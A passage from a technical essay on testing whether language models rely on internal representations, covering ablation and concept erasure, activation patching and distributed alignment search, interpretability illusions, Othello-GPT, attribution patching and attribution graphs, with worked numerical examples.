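Another remedy is to remove many combinations of units instead of one unit at a time. In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ask which units tend to be intact when a network succeeds. Suppose a network has two interchangeable copies of a feature and fails only if both are missing. Each copy is intact in two of the three successful cases, so by itself it seems fairly unimportant. But the two are never missing together in those cases, and this dependence reveals the redundancy. Nam and colleagues express such dependence as a share of the total uncertainty about which units are intact. The share would be about 14% in this example, and it averaged 4.6% in their small network,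 which predicted the characteristics of animals. The number of combinations doubles with every unit, so applying the idea to a language model would mean sampling a tiny fraction of them.

The rest of the network may also seem to respond when a feature is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Part of this "self-repair" is a side effect of the step that rescales activation vectors to a standard size. For example, if two contributions at right angles have sizes 3 and 4, the vector has length 5, and rescaling it to length 1 makes them 0.6 and 0.8. If an eraser removes the first, rescaling increases the second from 0.8 to 1.0. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that rescaling makes up for around 30% of the direct effect of a removed attention head, one of the parallel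 parts of an attention module.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of the rest isn't a response to the removal. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied these neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value (a dose of 1) through no signal (0) to the signal for the opposite verdict (−1). Of 81 later components, 68 changed their effect on the verdict roughly in proportion to the dose, and 52 of those pushed against the signal. These "counterweights" were already opposing the signal in the normal run. If the main neuron adds 4 to the score for "true" and a counterweight subtracts 1, the total is 3. Removing the signal takes both contributions to zero, so the score falls by 3 instead of 4, as if another component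 had compensated for the loss.

A fall of 3 is the right measure of reliance, because reliance concerns the difference a feature makes to everything downstream. Counterweights are misleading only if we want to measure the neuron's own contribution. A true backup, which does nothing until the main signal disappears, would be a more serious problem. Some evidence suggests that such backups are rarer than they seemed, but it comes mostly from one task and from components that Ahmad and colleagues chose because they promote or suppress words related to truth.

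Finally, the information may survive in nonlinear form. In the earlier example, where a network chooses the verb from the product of *u* and *v*, LEACE would leave both entries unchanged, because each has the same mean for singular and plural nouns. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can in general erase nonlinear information without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose, because a network could in principle encrypt the nonlinear information.

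Researchers have made progress in more ordinary cases. Avitan and Goldberg (2026), in *MANCE*, alter vectors step by step to defeat a classifier while keeping them close to the activations that natural text produces. They report the best results so far on nonlinear erasure, in tests that include 13 language models. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes an eraser that kept leakage at chance, but it removed more of another variable when that variable depended more on the erased property. *MUtE* (2026) still calls general nonlinear erasure an open challenge.

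### When removal does damage of its own

Performance may drop because the model lost something other than the intended property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) traces this problem to the probe. It proves that a probe can give weight to a correlated feature even when the intended feature alone would classify every example correctly.

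This can happen with the two-number network, which chooses the verb from 3*p* and ignores the topic entry *q*. Suppose a researcher wants to erase topic and has only recipes with plural nouns, at (1, 1), and match reports with singular nouns, at (−1, −1). A probe that reads only *q* classifies them all correctly, with each point at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A probe that weights *p* and *q* equally also classifies them correctly, with each point at a distance of 1.41. Training that favors a wide margin will produce the second probe. Projecting out its direction moves both points to (0, 0), and the network can no longer choose a verb. The researcher concludes that the network relied on topic, although its weight on topic is zero. Kumar and colleagues' proof requires the correlation to hold only for the examples closest to the boundary.

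To see whether this happens in practice, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which a certain property never varied, so using it would not have helped them classify the examples. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never". Removing negation should not have affected its accuracy. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for INLP, accuracy eventually fell to chance. For tweet classifiers, where the property was the author's gender or race, accuracy fell below 60%. Amnesic probing would have wrongly found that all of these classifiers used the property.

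LEACE doesn't use a probe, but it can't avoid the difficulty completely. In the earlier set of 1,000 texts, topic and number agree 95% of the time, so an eraser that hides topic from linear probes has to change number as well. LEACE turns (*p*, *q*) into (*p* − 0.9*q*, 0). For "knives" in a recipe, the network's result drops from 3 to 0.3, and for "players" in a match report it rises from 3 to 5.7. The network always chooses the same verb as before, but its confidence changes a lot, so a researcher who measured confidence would again detect reliance on topic. Fitting the eraser on texts in which all four combinations of topic and number are equally common solves the problem here. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also discusses SPLINCE, an eraser that preserves the relation between the vectors and the label for the task.

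Random directions are a weak control for this kind of damage. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction is usually nearly perpendicular to any particular feature, so removing a few such directions does little harm. The direction an eraser removes may overlap with several features the model uses. Kumar and colleagues' more demanding test applies the eraser to a model known not to use the property, but researchers can seldom obtain such a version of a large language model.

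An erased vector may also be unlike anything the model normally produces. Suppose the reading along *w* is 5 for plural nouns and 3 for singular ones. Projection sets it to 0 for both. If the later layers treat low readings as singular, 0 is a more strongly singular reading than any real noun has, and the model will favor "is" for both kinds of noun. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, this is a dose of −4 for a plural noun, when −1 would already make it look singular. LEACE avoids this particular problem by setting the reading to its mean, which is 4 if the two kinds of noun are equally common.

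Even setting a feature to its mean may produce a vector that matches no possible input. Every English noun in a sentence like "The boy with the keys locks the door" is singular or plural, so no sentence shows what the vector for a noun without number should be. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses erasure only for symptoms of disease, which can be absent, and describes it as ill-defined for properties such as gender and occupation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, divide departures from natural activations into harmless ones, which do not affect the later layers, and "pernicious" ones, which set off computations that normal inputs never trigger. It is hard to tell which kind an intervention has produced. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, ran tests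 with artificially planted pathways and found that common measures of distance from natural activations were poor guides, though they studied replacement and not removal.

### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure how well an intervention works before looking at the model's output. They train separate "validation probes" on unaltered vectors, using data in which the properties are independent, and then apply them to the altered vectors.

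*Completeness* measures how fully the intervention changed its target. If the intervention removes grammatical number perfectly, the validation probe should give singular and plural a probability of 0.5 each. With two labels, completeness is 1 minus twice the distance from 0.5, so a probe that still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 yields 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. *Selectivity* measures how little the intervention changed another property. It is 1 minus the shift in that property's probabilities, as a fraction of the largest possible shift. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*CS*/(*C* + *S*). It is low if either of them is low, so an intervention that does nothing doesn't score well just because its selectivity is perfect.

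Canby and colleagues applied these measures to BERT's choice of verb. The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, and the other property was that of the noun just before the verb. At the last layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33, a selectivity of 0.78 and a reliability of 0.46. RLACE, another linear eraser, scored 0.30, 0.78 and 0.43. AlterRep, which uses the same kind of classifiers as INLP but pushes the vector toward the opposite number, scored 1.00, 0.72 and 0.83. At every layer, the removal methods were less reliable than all the methods they tested for changing the value.

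These figures may be unfair to removal, as Canby and colleagues recognize. The validation probes were not trained on vectors without number, so their outputs for such vectors may mean little. LEACE's guarantee concerns probes trained afresh on the erased vectors. But the model's later layers, like the validation probes, were trained on ordinary vectors and are not retrained after the erasure. If a fixed probe still confidently classifies an erased vector as singular, the later layers may do so too, even if no new probe could learn to tell singular from plural. Researchers therefore need to check erasure with both fixed and newly trained probes. The selectivity scores provide narrower evidence because they cover only one other property.

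### What a removal result supports

A drop in performance is good evidence of reliance when the eraser is precise, the property is independent of other useful properties in the data used to fit the eraser, and random removal does little. The evidence is stronger if returning the labels restores performance and the new mistakes are the ones that losing the property should cause. We can then say that, on inputs like those tested, the computation after this layer depends on information about the property. The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech nearly meets this standard, because LEACE and mean projection pass both of amnesic probing's controls and the original study found the expected mistakes. It is much less clear how heavily BERT relies on them, because the size of the drop depends on the eraser.

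A null result supports only the narrower claim that the rest of the model doesn't need what the eraser removed at that point. It rules out less when later layers could rebuild the erased information. Elazar and colleagues erased phrase boundaries at BERT's last layer, where only the final scoring of words followed, so no later layer could have rebuilt them. The null result there is fairly strong evidence that the final scoring doesn't use phrase boundaries, but it isn't evidence about earlier layers. In the runs with hidden words, erasing phrase boundaries from some of the middle layers slightly reduced accuracy.

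Removing a feature also tests only part of what the representation-reliance test requires. A model that has lost the information about whether a noun is singular or plural should be equally likely to produce "is" or "are", but many other kinds of damage would have the same effect. A researcher has to change the feature's value from singular to plural to make the model switch from "is" to "are".

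## Testing reliance by changing a feature's value

Changing a feature's value is a stronger test than erasing it because the researcher can predict a particular new output. A model choosing only between "is" and "are" might produce the predicted verb by luck, but if it has to choose among fifty names and switches to the predicted one, luck is an unlikely explanation. Harding's modify and correct interventions have this advantage too. The researcher also doesn't have to guess what the vector for a noun without number would look like, because the model regularly produces vectors for plural nouns.

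### Patching, steering and interchange

The simplest way to change a value is to replace it with the value from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain this method, called patching, with a model that can complete sentences about where landmarks are. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations of one component, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activations substituted at that component. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling the location.

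This patch copies everything the component holds. To copy a single feature, one patches along a direction *v* of length 1. If *h* is the vector to be edited and *s* is the vector from the other input, the source, then

*h′* = *h* + (*v*·*s* − *v*·*h*)*v*.

The formula moves *h* along *v* until *h* and *s* have the same component in that direction. In the two-number network, "knife" in a recipe is (−1, 1) and "players" in a match report is (1, −1). Patching along (1, 0) turns the first vector into (1, 1), which changes the output from "is" to "are" and leaves the topic as a recipe.

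Steering adds a chosen multiple of a direction, *h′* = *h* + α*v*, so it needs no source. For "knife", an α of 2 gives the same result as the patch. An α of 20 also gives "are", but it makes *p* 19, a value that no noun produces. Strong steering can therefore produce the expected output by putting the model into states it never enters on its own.

Researchers call a patch an interchange intervention when an explicit algorithm predicts its effect. They run the algorithm on one input, but set one of its variables to the value it has on a second input, the source. They then make the same change in the network by replacing the part of the activations that is supposed to hold this variable with the corresponding activations from the source. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of input pairs on which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

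For example, GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once, here "Mary". Earlier research suggests that the model represents whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Later attention heads then attend less to the name in that position and copy the other one. The source could be the same sentence with the opening "When John and Mary". The right completion is still "Mary", but the repeated name now comes first. If the researcher copies only this position information into the model's processing of the original sentence, the model should attend less to the first name there, "Mary", and answer "John". Neither sentence produces "John" by itself, so the patch can't work just by carrying over the source's answer.

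### Distributed alignment search

Researchers seldom know in advance which direction holds a variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it from the effects of patches:

1. Choose a layer, a position in the text and a number of dimensions.
2. Rotate the activation vectors for both inputs, at first in an arbitrary way.
3. Replace the chosen number of coordinates in one rotated vector with those from the other, then rotate back.
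4. Let the network finish its run, and compare its output with the algorithm's prediction.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the prediction more probable, and repeat with other pairs.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and the researcher then tests the learned direction on new pairs. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction for the position of the repeated name in GPT-2 Small's residual stream, after layer 8 and at the last word. Patching along this direction produced the predicted wrong name in 74.8% of test sentences, which used new names, objects, places and wording.

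DAS seems better than a probe for finding features the model uses, because it is trained to produce an effect rather than to predict labels. But this also means that DAS will select any direction that produces the effect, whether or not the model normally uses it.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known case of researchers decoding a large set of features and then editing them is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues built in 2022. They trained it on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as F5 D6 C3, without describing the rules or the board. It learned to continue the lists with legal moves, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that there are far too many possible games for it to have memorized them. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

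Goldstein and Levinstein explain why this doesn't settle whether the model uses what the probe decodes. The activations might record only the list of moves, and a probe that had learned the rules in its own training could work out the board from that list. This worry is serious here because the successful probes had a hidden layer, while linear probes for black, white and blank were wrong more than 20% of the time.

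The rules of Othello determine how an edit should change which moves are legal. A player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own. Suppose part of a row reads blank, white, black, and it is black's turn. Black may play on the blank square because that traps the white disc. If an edit turns the white disc black, the move no longer traps anything in that row, so it becomes illegal unless it traps discs in another direction. The edit leaves the list of moves that the model received unchanged.

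Kenneth Li's team changed the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output for one square changed to a different state, and repeated the edit at successive layers. They then took the model's most probable moves, using as many as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Scored against the edited board, the model averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

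In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that the model's format was simpler than these probes had suggested, because linear probes can tell the current player's discs from the opponent's. The original linear probes had failed because they were trained to tell black from white. The players alternate, so a disc's color depends jointly on whose disc it is and whose turn it is, much as the noun's number depended on the product of *u* and *v* in the earlier example. Adding a multiple of the direction for "mine" or "theirs" changed the model's moves about as reliably as the earlier edits had.

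The results don't show that the model tracks the board for anything beyond choosing legal moves. Li, Cao and Cheung point out in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* that the set of legal moves reveals most of the board, so a model that kept only what it needed to choose a legal move would still hold nearly everything a board probe could find. This limits what the decoding shows about general models of the world, but a model that uses a feature only to find legal moves still relies on it.

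The edits also bear on Ramsey's stricter demand that a feature serve as a stand-in. Whether a move is legal depends on how several squares line up, so the right response to an edit on one square depends on the others. With three possible states for each of 64 squares, there are too many boards for any network to store a separate answer for each. The later layers presumably combine the features of different squares according to where those squares lie, and the model finds legal moves because the features relate to one another as the discs do. In this respect, the features are more like the groove in Ramsey's toy car than like a firing pin. The success on unreachable boards supports this reading, since the model can't have learned responses to boards that never appeared in its training.

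### A patch that works along an unused direction

A patch can produce the predicted output even if the model never used the feature. Suppose a network's state is (*a*, *b*) and its output is simply *b*. On natural inputs, *a* is 1 or −1 and carries some property, while *b* is always 0. The property is perfectly decodable, and the network makes no use of it. A researcher now patches from an input with *a* = 1 into one with *a* = −1:

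| Part copied from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| *a* alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| *b* alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

The fourth row follows from the dot product of each state with (1, 1)/√2, which is 1/√2 for the source and −1/√2 for the other input. The difference is √2, and multiplying the direction by √2 gives (1, 1). Adding this to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The output changes from 0 to 1, as if the network had used the property.

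Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The direction combines a *disconnected* part, which varies with the property but has no effect on the output, with a *dormant* part, which could affect the output but doesn't vary on natural inputs. The difference in *a* determines how far the patch moves the state, and because the direction is diagonal, some of that movement changes *b*.

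A transformer's MLPs have plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP computes 3,072 numbers internally but adds only 768 to the residual stream, so changes in at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal state have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS inside the MLP of layer 8, which earlier research had found to contribute little to the task with the two names, and compared the result with the direction they had found in the residual stream. In the table, a shift of 100% means the model no longer prefers the right name on average.

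| What the patch replaces | Shift toward the predicted name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole internal state of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

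The MLP direction has a sizable effect, but most of that effect depends on a part of the direction that the rest of the network can't read. Copying the MLP's whole state, which includes everything the MLP normally does with the position, moves the preference slightly the wrong way. The residual-stream direction loses little of its effect when the researchers remove the part that the main name-copying heads can't read. Testing on new sentences doesn't expose the problem, because the MLP direction also had its effect on sentences unlike those used for training. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

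### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a disconnected part is no sign of an illusion. They use a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input *x* into the state (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, which equals *x*. Everyone in the dispute regards (0, 0, 1) as a faithful direction, since the third entry carries the signal. Yet part of this direction also has no effect on the output, and removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from *x* = 5 into *x* = 1 along the remainder moves the output only to 1.8, instead of 5. By the test used against the MLP direction, the faithful direction would also count as an illusion.

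The calculation omits scaling the remaining part to length 1, which Makelov and colleagues' method requires because it patches along the line that part spans. Wu and colleagues expect this scaling to make the result worse, but with it the output does reach 5. The test still can't tell the two directions apart in this network, because the supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also gives 5 after the same treatment. Both directions reduce to (0, 2, 1)/√5. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't always separate a faithful direction from an illusory one. Natural activations vary in many ways, and a faithful direction can include components that the next layer ignores.

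Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed only about 4% of answers, which they count as finding nothing. The average shift can mislead, since a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a shift of about 50% without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three such shifts together would reverse the answer. Their second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is more vulnerable to the criticism. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues note that such a direction only has to produce the source's answer.

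The best evidence against the MLP direction is that copying the MLP's whole state failed to move the answer the predicted way, although it transferred every difference between the two inputs at that point. This test doesn't depend on splitting the direction into parts. The MLP might still contain two position features whose effects cancel, like the last two rows of the (*a*, *b*) table. Makelov and colleagues find this less likely, partly because similar directions appear in random MLPs. Even then, the natural difference at that point would have no net effect on the output.

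### When a part does more than the whole

In the residual stream, changing the learned direction changed more answers than changing the whole vector that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that results of this kind are common and explain how they arise. If the changes are small enough for the network to respond roughly in proportion, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the (*a*, *b*) network, the change along one diagonal has an effect of 1, the change along the other has an effect of −1, and the whole change has an effect of 0.

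Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this at the last vector before the output, where copying the whole state must reproduce the source's output exactly. The direction learned by DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. In a typical task, its effect was between 1.64 and 3 times that of changing the entire input, depending on the model. DAS usually trains with a cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole input, it typically came within about 3%. The network was the same in both cases, so the excess came mostly from the training objective.

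In six small models, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 places compared. In one movie review, copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of changing the input, while patching only the direction DAS learned had 86%. Much of the excess came from attention, because a learned direction can make later heads attend to the edited position more than they normally would. Holding the attention weights at their original values removed 58% of the total excess but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

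In GPT-2 Small, changing the residual stream direction had a larger effect than changing the whole vector, yet there are independent reasons to think that the model uses something close to that direction. Such an excess therefore doesn't prove that a direction is useless, but it does mean that the size of a learned direction's effect can't be used to measure how heavily the model relies on the feature.

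### Why a reliance test needs a limit on format

DAS normally looks for a variable in a linear subspace, but the definition of an interchange intervention allows any reversible function in place of the rotation. The researcher would transform the vector with that function, exchange some of the resulting numbers and transform it back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the function may be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves the task. This is the theorem mentioned in connection with Harding's test. It requires, among other conditions, that different inputs produce different vectors at every layer and that every output can be produced from some vector at each layer.

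This is possible if the function works like a codebook that translates each vector into two entries, the value of the algorithm's variable and a serial number for the input. An interchange changes the value but keeps the serial number. No input produces "plural" with the serial number of a sentence about one knife, so the network's normal behavior doesn't determine which vector that combination should stand for. The function can translate it into any unused vector that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Every interchange then succeeds because the answers are built into the function.

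Sutter and colleagues trained functions of this kind on the Pythia language models, using the task with two names. The functions matched perfectly even on models with random weights, and they also succeeded on the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. Linear functions approached a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success rose roughly in step with the model's performance. The complex functions failed when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in training. The theorem guarantees that a matching function exists, but not that training on examples will find one that works on new examples.

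A reliance test needs a limit on format, and the results of interventions can't supply it, because without a limit they favor every algorithm equally. Setting the limit means deciding which ways of reading a vector count, and probing requires the same decision. If a researcher allows only linear functions, a network can rely on a variable, in the sense tested, only if a weighted sum can recover that variable. Passing the test therefore requires decodability in some restricted format. The codebook is the counterpart of a probe that memorizes its labels, and similar precautions help against both, such as testing on new names and comparing the results with those from an untrained network.

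Othello-GPT shows that the choice of format depends on the choice of property. A linear test for the current player's discs found a usable board in the model, but a linear test for black discs would have suggested that it had none. Allowing only linear tests is also not enough by itself, because the diagonal direction in the (*a*, *b*) network is as linear as any other.

### Steering and ordinary reliance

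A feature can be used to steer a model if some change to the feature moves the output in the intended way. The model ordinarily relies on the feature only if the feature's variation across actual inputs also moves the output. In the (*a*, *b*) network, setting *b* can steer the output, but the network doesn't ordinarily rely on *b*, because *b* has the same value for every actual input.

The same distinction matters for fact editing. The ROME method changes the weights of a single MLP so that a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example. Other researchers had found that this works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction of the MLP's internal state, and that the intervention has almost no effect without its disconnected part. This doesn't matter to an engineer who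 only wants a different answer, but the edit's success isn't evidence that the layer stored the original fact.

Whole-state patching is the most useful control because it involves no training and introduces no value that the source didn't produce. If copying one direction has a large effect but copying the whole state has none, the researcher has shown that the direction can steer the model, not that the model relies on it. The control works only if the two inputs differ in little besides the property. For subject–verb agreement, Tanyel and Ayvaz built pairs in which only the subject's number changed. DAS still had a larger effect than whole-state patching, by about as much as before, so other differences between the nouns didn't cause the gap.

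As with removal, a null result may only mean that the model has a second copy of the information. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also patched each place together with one other region of the sentence and measured how much patching the place added to the effect. At 4,300 places, even this did not significantly shift the output the expected way, but the learned direction still moved the output, usually only a little. This procedure would miss a feature with three or more copies.

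Another control is to identify which parts of the network write the feature and which read it. In GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues calculated the direction in the residual stream that most strongly shifts the name-copying heads from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the direction DAS had learned was 0.78, compared with 1 for identical directions and typically about 0.03 for two random ones. The learned direction also separated the two orders of names on natural inputs, and the heads that earlier research had identified as the source of the position signal wrote to it. These results are good evidence of ordinary reliance because they connect natural variation in the feature to the components that respond to it.

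The best evidence that Othello-GPT computes with the layout of the board comes from boards that no legal game can reach. This kind of checking is harder for those boards because there is no real game from which to copy the whole state. A researcher could still take the value for each square from a real game in which that square had the desired state. Each value would then be natural, though the combination would be new.

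## Testing reliance across a large network

The experiments that removed or changed features each began with a property the researcher had chosen, such as a noun's number or the state of a square on a board. If reliance is to decide which features count as representations, researchers also need to test features that nobody thought to look for. They can get many candidates from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn a "dictionary" of features for a layer. Suppose a model has 42 layers, each with a dictionary of 16,384 features. Removing each of the 688,128 features separately on 1,600 prompts would take about 1.1 billion runs of the model.

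Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 model, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Testing features one at a time also misses those with backup copies. Testing pairs could catch some of these, but 688,128 features form about 237 billion pairs.

### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by using gradients. Let *M* be a number that summarizes the output, such as the score for "are" minus the score for "is". If an intervention changes an activation from *a* to *a* + δ, its true effect is

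Δ = *M*(*a* + δ) − *M*(*a*),

and measuring it takes a separate run for each intervention. The estimate is

Δ̂ = ∇*M*(*a*) · δ,

where the gradient ∇*M* lists how fast *M* changes with each entry of *a*. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds the gradients for every layer in one backward pass through the network. To estimate the effect of removing a dictionary feature that adds *z* times a direction *d* to the vector, one sets δ to −*zd*. The 1.1 billion runs shrink to 1,600 forward and 1,600 backward passes. Patching from a second prompt adds one more forward pass per pair.

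In the two-number network, *M* is 3*p* + 0*q* and the gradient is (3, 0), so the estimates are exact. In a transformer, which is not linear, they can be badly wrong. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two positions and gives the first a weight of 1/(1 + *e*^−*s*). At *s* = 10, the weight is almost 1 and the slope is only 0.000045. An intervention that changes *s* to −10 lowers the weight by almost 1. The estimated change is −20 × 0.000045, or −0.0009, which is about a thousand times too small.

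Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching misses important components in this way, and also when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component adds 5 to the output directly and subtracts 4.5 through later layers, its total effect is 0.5. Overestimating the subtraction by 11% makes the estimated total almost zero. To fix the attention problem, they recalculate the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for what follows. To fix cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the estimates. They then actually patch the highest-ranked components. This catches false alarms but not misses, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how much they have missed.

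One can also check each estimate without running the intervention. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, approximate the error as

Δ − Δ̂ ≈ ½ δᵀ*H*δ,

where *H*, the Hessian, describes how the gradient itself changes. Most of this curvature comes from the rest of the network and not from the component. In three families of models, it was 2 to 66 times the component's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Their reliability score divides the size of this error term by the size of the estimate, so a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate.

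In the attention example the score is 10, a clear warning that the estimate is unreliable. Adding the error term improves the estimate only to −0.01, but splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one gives −0.86. Zhang and Wang report that a five-step correction reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Because the correction takes extra passes for each component, they apply it only where the score is high. Even a perfect correction would only match the result of patching one component at a time, which misses features with backups.

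### From dictionaries to attribution graphs

The screen can only test features that someone has listed. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which suggests that networks store more features than they have dimensions, as overlapping directions of which only a few are active at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It takes an activation vector *x* and computes

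*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ), *x̂* = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *z* is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of *W*_d is that feature's direction. Training minimizes ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁, which penalizes both reconstruction error and the total strength of the active features. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) expands the 2,304 entries of a Gemma-2-2B vector into 73,728 features.

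Training the dictionary uses no labels, so researchers must then work out what each feature responds to. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet came from such a dictionary. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that its discoverers checked that it responds to the bridge in many languages and in images, and that nothing else activates it as strongly. Amplifying the feature steers the model toward the bridge, but that alone doesn't show that the model relies on it in ordinary use.

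A sparse autoencoder describes the network's state at one layer. A transcoder instead describes a step in the computation by learning to predict an MLP's output from its input through a similar layer of sparse features. Each feature therefore has one direction in the input that activates it and another that it adds to the output. Crosscoders extend the idea to several layers at once.

An attribution graph uses such features to trace one output on one prompt. The researcher substitutes the sparse features for the MLPs and holds the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. Wherever the substitute's output differs from the real MLP's, the researcher adds the difference back as an error term. The input to any feature is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and a constant. For two features at the same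 position, leaving aside any route through attention, the contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is

*z*ₛ (write direction of *s* · read direction of *t*).

The graph shows these contributions as arrows, and the researcher usually deletes the weakest ones. Suppose a feature that promotes a line break receives 2.5 from a feature for "near the end of the line", 0.9 from one for "long word next" and 0.6 from error terms. The graph then leaves 15% of the input unexplained. The error terms make the total correct but don't show what information they carry, so the network could rely on a property that appears nowhere else in the graph. Because attention is held fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why an attention head attended to particular positions.

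A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output through a different computation from the MLP's, so researchers have to test a graph on the original network. They suppress or replace a feature there, let the change affect everything downstream, and check whether the later features and the output change as expected from the graph's arrows.

### How a model decides to break a line

The most detailed example is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines end in fixed-width text. The model's input contains no count of characters. In the main example, the text wraps at 50 characters and the last line has reached 42 with the word "called". The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Since that does not fit, the model correctly predicts a line break.

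Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching alone and made little progress, because they did not know to separate the line's width from the number of characters used so far, or that the model represents the width only at the line-break tokens. They learned both from the attribution graph. In the graph, features for the previous line's width and for the current position activate features for being close to the limit. These near-limit features combine with features for the planned word "aluminum" to activate a feature that makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely.

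Ten of the features track the character count. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges overlap. A linear probe can predict the count from the activations after layer 1 almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.985), but the model does not store the count along one direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The ten features mark places along this curve, and mixing two or three neighboring features approximates the points in between.

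To test reliance, they removed the six-dimensional subspace at one early layer. Compared with removing a random subspace of the same size, this had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count's value, using

new vector = old vector − average for the true count + average for another count.

They made this change at the last two tokens in three early layers. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

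Certain attention heads use the curve to compare the character count with the line width. In a simplified version, count *i* sits on a circle at angle θ*i* and line width *k* at angle θ*k*. If a head rotates the counts by θε and takes the dot product with the width, the result is cos(θ(*k* − *i* − ε)), which is greatest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the width. If both numbers were stored along a straight line instead, the product would be proportional to *ik*, which grows with the count and has no peak near the end of the text line. Claude's curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that align the count and width curves in this way. The output of one head alone would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so several heads use different offsets, and their combined outputs distinguish the distances.

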